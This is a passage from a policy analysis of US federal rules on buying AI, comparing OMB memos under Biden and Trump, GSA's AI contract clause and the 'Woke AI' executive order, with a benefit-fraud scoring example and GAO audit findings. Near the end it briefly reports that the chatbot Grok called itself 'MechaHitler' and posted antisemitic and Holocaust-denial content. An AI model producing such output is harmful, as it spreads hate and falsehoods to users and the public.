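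In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for large language models that US-incorporated entities develop, manage and operate, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The preference is much easier to apply, because a buyer can look up where a company is incorporated, but it depends more on that than on where people did the work. The final clause still has terms on foreign control. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that contractors needn't pass these terms down for models whose code and training data are public, but that this exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public.

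M-25-22 therefore has no working definition. The GSA drafts came closer to one, but only for language models and only in contracts that use GSA's clause.

### An example: software that flags suspicious benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that scores each claim for possible fraud. The agency withholds payment on high-scoring claims until an investigator reviews them. Although the investigator decides whether a claim is fraudulent, the score alone determines whose payment is delayed. The software is therefore probably rights-impacting under M-24-10 and high-impact under M-25-21.

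If the agency had signed the contract in February 2025, M-24-18 would have applied. Where practicable, the solicitation had to disclose the rights-impacting use and whether the agency planned to notify claimants and let them appeal. The contract had to provide for:

- the information that the agency needed for the minimum practices
- regular monitoring and tests with the agency's own data
- results of tests for discrimination, where appropriate
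- reports of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours, as far as practicable
- any vendor help that the agency needed with notices and appeals
- protection against lock-in, where relevant and practicable

It also should have barred the vendor from training commercial models on the claims.

If the agency issued the solicitation in January 2026, M-25-22 would apply. The agency would have to disclose the likely high-impact use in the solicitation when practicable, and tell bidders what documentation it needed. It would also have to test the competing products as far as practicable. The contract would have to ensure compliance with M-25-21 and cover privacy, data and intellectual property rights, monitoring, and vendor lock-in. The agency could choose whether to include terms on incident reports, discrimination tests, and help with appeals, unless it needed them to comply with M-25-21.

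The difference would matter if, say, an update caused the software to flag thousands of honest claims. A contract that followed M-24-18 would normally have required a vendor that noticed the problem to tell the agency within three days. Under M-25-22, the agency might have to find the problem through its own monitoring, for which OMB suggests evaluations every quarter or half-year.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' purchase of software that helps assess veterans' benefit claims suggests that good contract terms are hard to write. The officials in charge told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that they had struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). They also found the department's standard contract language for AI outdated and too weak on security.

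### How long did the Biden rules apply?

M-24-18 required contracts for rights- or safety-impacting AI, including existing ones, to comply by 1 December 2024. For other AI, it covered only renewals and new solicitations from 23 March 2025, and OMB rescinded the memo on 3 April. M-25-22 covers renewals and solicitations from 30 September 2025, with no earlier date for high-impact AI. So for almost six months, neither memo's contract terms applied to new solicitations, though M-25-21 already governed how agencies used the AI they bought.

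Few contracts, if any, probably went from solicitation to signature in those eleven days. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award. There is therefore almost no basis for claiming that M-24-18's rules on general-purpose chatbots protected the public or held agencies back. The memo also cannot explain much of the slow adoption that the White House complained about in April 2025. Vendors and agencies may have changed their plans in anticipation of the rules, but showing that would require separate evidence.

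The rules for rights- and safety-impacting AI lasted about four months, so they could have had some effect. But Veterans Affairs had extensions for meeting the minimum practices in almost all its covered uses, so it probably had less to write into its contracts.

A note in GAO's timeline says a presidential order rescinded M-24-18 even earlier, in January 2025. This is probably a mistake, because M-25-22 states that it rescinds M-24-18.

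### What agencies did next

M-25-22 gave GSA 100 days to plan public buying guides and 200 days to build a repository where agencies could share contract language, prices and advice. GSA could meet the first deadline without publishing a guide. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to revise their buying procedures, three months after they had to start using the new terms.

In April 2026 GAO found that four agencies were not prepared to contribute to the repository: the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments, and GSA itself. None of their policies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. Veterans Affairs, for example, had retired a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 without documenting the lessons, although it was buying other tools for the same purpose. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. GAO had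 examined the policies in force in September 2025, before the deadline for revising them, so some agencies may have improved since.

GAO's audit is useful, but it doesn't test compliance with either memo clause by clause. It examined 13 acquisitions, with 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, before the general terms of either memo took effect. It does show what happens when contracts lack such terms:

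- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) couldn't share a model's assessments of disaster damage with federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the necessary data rights.
- Another FEMA team used an existing contract to save time, and then couldn't require the vendor to test its disaster-planning tool after the award.
- Officials on Maven, a military program that analyzes imagery, couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the early contracts lacked clear requirements.

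M-25-22 has provisions that address all these problems. But officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed (the fifth was the Commerce Department) reported limited access to experts such as data scientists. An agency without such experts may obtain the right to test a system but be unable to run the tests.

Officials also told GAO that ready-made contract terms would help. GSA has since supplied some in its clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. They also have seven days to report changes that materially increase bias or weaken safeguards, according to Will. These duties restore part of what M-25-22 dropped, though the 72-hour rule covers violations of the clause, not AI incidents as such.

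The clause excludes AI that contractors use only internally, much as M-25-22 does. But it expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, even though M-25-22 might exempt some of them as common commercial products. The clause applies only to large language models, so the agency in the fraud example would still have to write most of its own terms if its software used another kind of model.

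## Did the buying rules regulate AI companies?

Buying rules in effect regulate AI companies if they change what the companies build or offer to customers other than the government. This would happen if a vendor retrained the model it sells to everyone because agencies demanded it, even though no law required the change. Writing extra documents for one agency or adding a special setting for federal users only meets a customer's terms.

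By this test, there is little evidence that either administration's rules have regulated anyone so far. But they could have done so in several ways, and the rules that came closest were written after the four memos.

### How a contract could change a product

The buying rules could influence AI companies most simply through shared costs. A developer usually trains and tests a model once for all its customers, so if federal contracts call for certain tests or records, the developer may find it easiest to produce them for everyone. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies typically adjust what they expect of contractors to match OMB's guidance, so memos addressed to agencies may have a "ripple effect" on companies. The firm was writing about the 2025 memos, but the same reasoning applies to Biden's.

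Biden's memos had little time to work this way, since M-24-18's general terms covered new solicitations for only eleven days. M-25-22's terms have applied to new solicitations since the fall of 2025, but developers' documentation doesn't seem to have improved much. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, wrote that independent assessments found information about models and their training data increasingly opaque. Hickok's example was xAI, which acknowledged political bias in its documentation for the chatbot Grok 4 but didn't use the word "bias" in its document for Grok 4.1.

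Companies might also change their products because the government is such a large customer, which is why Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) suggested that federal buying could affect the whole industry. The sums vary widely. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to the Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025). But Hickok reports that xAI sells Grok to civilian agencies for $0.42 per agency under an 18-month contract, and that OpenAI charged $1. In October 2026 GSA announced a 40% discount on Anthropic's models with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

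No company would redesign its main product to keep a 42-cent contract. Companies presumably offer these prices to win larger contracts later, and the Brennan Center argues that the administration can use that hope to pressure them. If so, the government's influence depends on revenue that companies expect but don't yet have, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

Other buyers could also copy the federal terms. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) advised private companies to borrow the structure of GSA's new AI clause, which combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava also warned companies not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. This is advice from a blog post published less than six weeks after the clause took effect, so it doesn't show that any buyer has copied the clause.

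### The memos as a model for other organizations

Friedler and Selbst make the fullest case for the memos' influence outside government. They argue that any large organization that wants its different units to follow the same principles needs an "intermediate instrument" like the OMB memos. OMB required specific practices and left the details to each agency. Canada's government instead has its departments fill out a questionnaire, and the resulting risk score determines which procedures and approvals a system needs. They think Biden's use memo survives both in Trump's version and as a model for organizations outside the government.

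Their examples are better evidence of the need for such documents than of OMB's influence. They cite a June 2022 Microsoft standard and a June 2021 framework from the Government Accountability Office. Both came out well before M-24-10, so neither could have copied it. Their third example is a set of safeguards from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies. The page they cite is from July 2024, after M-24-10, but they don't claim that the group took its approach from OMB. Their list of similar documents includes none from a state government.

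Even if many organizations copied the minimum practices, that would constrain vendors less than regulating them would. A hospital that adopts the practices changes how it tests and supervises AI, but the vendor can keep selling it the same product. The vendor would have a reason to change the product only if enough customers rejected it or demanded the same improvement.

Some advocates wanted OMB to put more of the burden on vendors. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed that vendors submit impact assessments before a sale and that independent evaluators check the vendors' claims. Under both administrations, OMB instead made the agencies responsible for impact assessments.

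### Why the memos need contract clauses

The memos bind only federal agencies and set no rules for private AI. Perkins Coie adds that any change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation that would bind contractors must be consistent with Part 12 of that regulation, which carries out a statutory preference for commercial products and gives their sellers fewer compliance duties.

This preference makes it much harder for the government to regulate companies through what it buys. When an agency buys a commercial product, it mostly takes what the company already sells to others, often on the company's terms. For example, GSA's Schedule contracts, which other agencies can order from, typically include vendors' standard license agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

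The closest thing to a government-wide AI contract term is GSA's clause. Hogan Lovells' *March 20, 2026 Deadline for Comments on GSA’s Proposed AI Clause Extended* (2026) called the first draft the first of its kind, which suggests that the FAR had no equivalent in March 2026. The final clause isn't part of the FAR either. GSA issued it as a "class deviation" from its own acquisition regulation, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, Will reports. As of early October, GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking, but it planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts on 6 November 2026.

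The clause goes against commercial practice because it overrides any conflicting terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains. Palantir, a large government software contractor, had urged GSA to withdraw the June draft, arguing that the terms were incompatible with how companies sell AI and that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule. Other companies warned that they might sell to agencies through contracts outside GSA, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

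So far, companies' influence on GSA's AI clause has been more visible than its effect on them. GSA's March draft covered AI in general. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June draft, which concerned government data in large language models. After receiving more than 75 further comments, GSA applied the subcontractor duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as the chipmaker Nvidia had asked. It also set a cap, 25% of the affected order's value, on what a contractor must pay to remove a system after a termination for cause.

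One duty in the final clause does apply to the model itself. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" it to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty. Because a developer usually trains one model for many customers, this duty could affect everyone who uses the model. But most developers would probably say they already make such efforts, so it may not require them to change anything.

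### Order 14319 and the rules on what a model says

That duty comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. In it, the White House told agencies to buy only large language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
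- **Ideological neutrality:** the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images. David Sacks, the White House adviser who designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that DEI was the main target, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

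OMB turned the order into instructions in M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. When an agency seeks bids for a language model, it must request at least:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more, including system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers), content filters, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

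The requirements apply to all solicitations for language models after 11 December 2025, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies. Where practicable, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. Contracts should treat the requirements as material to payment, which helps an agency end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor must then also pay for removing the system. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

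The four earlier memos mainly govern what an agency does with a system. If officials use a chatbot only to tidy up their emails, the political slant of its answers doesn't make it high-impact under M-25-21. M-26-04 applies however the agency uses the chatbot, because the memo's conditions concern the chatbot's answers. M-24-18 set a partial precedent by calling for general-purpose chatbots to come with safeguards against false, violent or illegal output, but Biden's OMB set no condition about a model's ideology. A news story carried by MarketBeat described Trump's order as the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behavior of AI.

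The new conditions are milder than the order's title suggests. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example by sharing its system prompt or evaluations. OMB set no test that a model must pass and left "such as DEI" out of its version of the principle. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the result fairly in its title.

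GSA softened the conditions again in its final clause. It dropped the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments, though contractors must still document how they meet the principles if asked. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change with a "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

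### May a buyer choose what a model says?

Defenders of the order mostly argue that the government is only choosing what to buy. In the order, the White House wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. MLex, a regulatory news service, gave the legal argument that the First Amendment stops the government from banning certain types of speech but lets it send a message through its spending. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who thought the order "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly worded.

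Critics reply that the order is itself partisan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that it names left-leaning ideas, such as systemic racism, but no right-leaning ones. In a story that Jewish World Review carried, Jain said that imposing this view on private companies' tools could lead to a First Amendment challenge, depending on how agencies applied the order.

Others object that the terms are too vague. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who worked in Biden's White House, told Route Fifty that the ambiguity lets the administration decide what is acceptable, which gives it power over the output of companies' models. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had a similar worry about GSA's clause. McSherry supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "ideological content" means, and fears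 that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors they dislike.

The argument that the government is free to choose what it buys is convincing when an agency judges the product it is buying. An agency that needs factual answers can reasonably reject a chatbot that gets history wrong to suit an ideology. The argument is much weaker if officials threaten a company's contracts because of an answer its public chatbot gave. The Brennan Center considers this a real danger and notes that Trump had recently threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts after falling out with Elon Musk.

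The order makes these two cases hard to separate because it covers how a model was developed, and companies build many products on the same model. In the Brennan Center's example, a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change would probably get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. A former federal AI official told Route Fifty that companies might instead create one version for agencies and another for the public. Under the test used here, only a change in the student's answer would count as regulation.

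Hickok, by contrast, supported M-26-04's aim of neutral, accurate models but thought the memo too weak to achieve it, because vendors largely evaluate themselves and are usually the only ones to receive users' complaints. The memo also requires agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable, and most leading developers already had contracts.

### Did any developer change its product?

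None of these supporters or critics names a general product that a developer changed because of the order. Several leading developers said nothing publicly when Trump signed it, according to the story MarketBeat carried. The Brennan Center thought companies might respond only by describing their models as neutral.

Grok is the most useful case because people had already complained about it. In July 2025, before the order, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic comments. In response to the public scandal, xAI apologized and said it had updated the model. A coalition that included Hickok's group later warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing its conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told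 a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but vendors watching xAI's case had little reason to believe this.

Some changes could have escaped notice. The public can't inspect the versions of models that companies supply to the government, or the results of any tests that agencies run on them. A developer could also adjust a public model without explaining why. Even if models became more neutral on political questions, it would be hard to tell whether the order caused the change, since ordinary customers may also want more neutral models.

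### Did critics judge both administrations by the same standard?

People who think the government shouldn't use its buying power to shape AI had reason to object to both administrations. In M-24-18, OMB wanted vendors to filter training data and prevent certain kinds of output, and in M-24-10 it wanted agencies to reduce disparities that were legal. Critics of Trump's order tended to describe such aims favorably. A Brookings commentary, for example, presented Biden's approach as accountability for unlawful discrimination and discussed Trump's under the heading "An invitation to discriminate?"

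Someone who objects only to conditions on viewpoint can consistently accept Biden's rules and reject Trump's. An agency can measure whether a fraud detector wrongly flags one racial group more often than another, and the result matters to the people it flags. It is much harder to measure whether an essay about racism is ideological, and a government that makes this judgment is closer to policing opinions.

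The complaint about vagueness is less consistent, because M-24-10 also used broad terms, such as "harmful bias" and decreased "equity", which officials with different politics could have read very differently. The main difference is that Biden's OMB tied those terms to particular uses with serious effects, while M-26-04 applies to every language model an agency buys.

Some critics applied the same standard to both administrations. Hickok's group pressed each for independent evaluation and more public information, and Hickok credited each for moving in that direction. Quinn Anex-Ries, who had welcomed Trump's April 2025 memos, opposed the neutrality terms in GSA's drafts, then told Will that the pared-back final clause left less room for political abuse.

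The administration has also been inconsistent. In April 2025 it promised fewer reporting duties in AI purchases, but eight months later OMB told agencies to collect a new set of documents from vendors. Palantir argued in its comments on GSA's June draft that the proposed clause was contrary to the administration's priorities.
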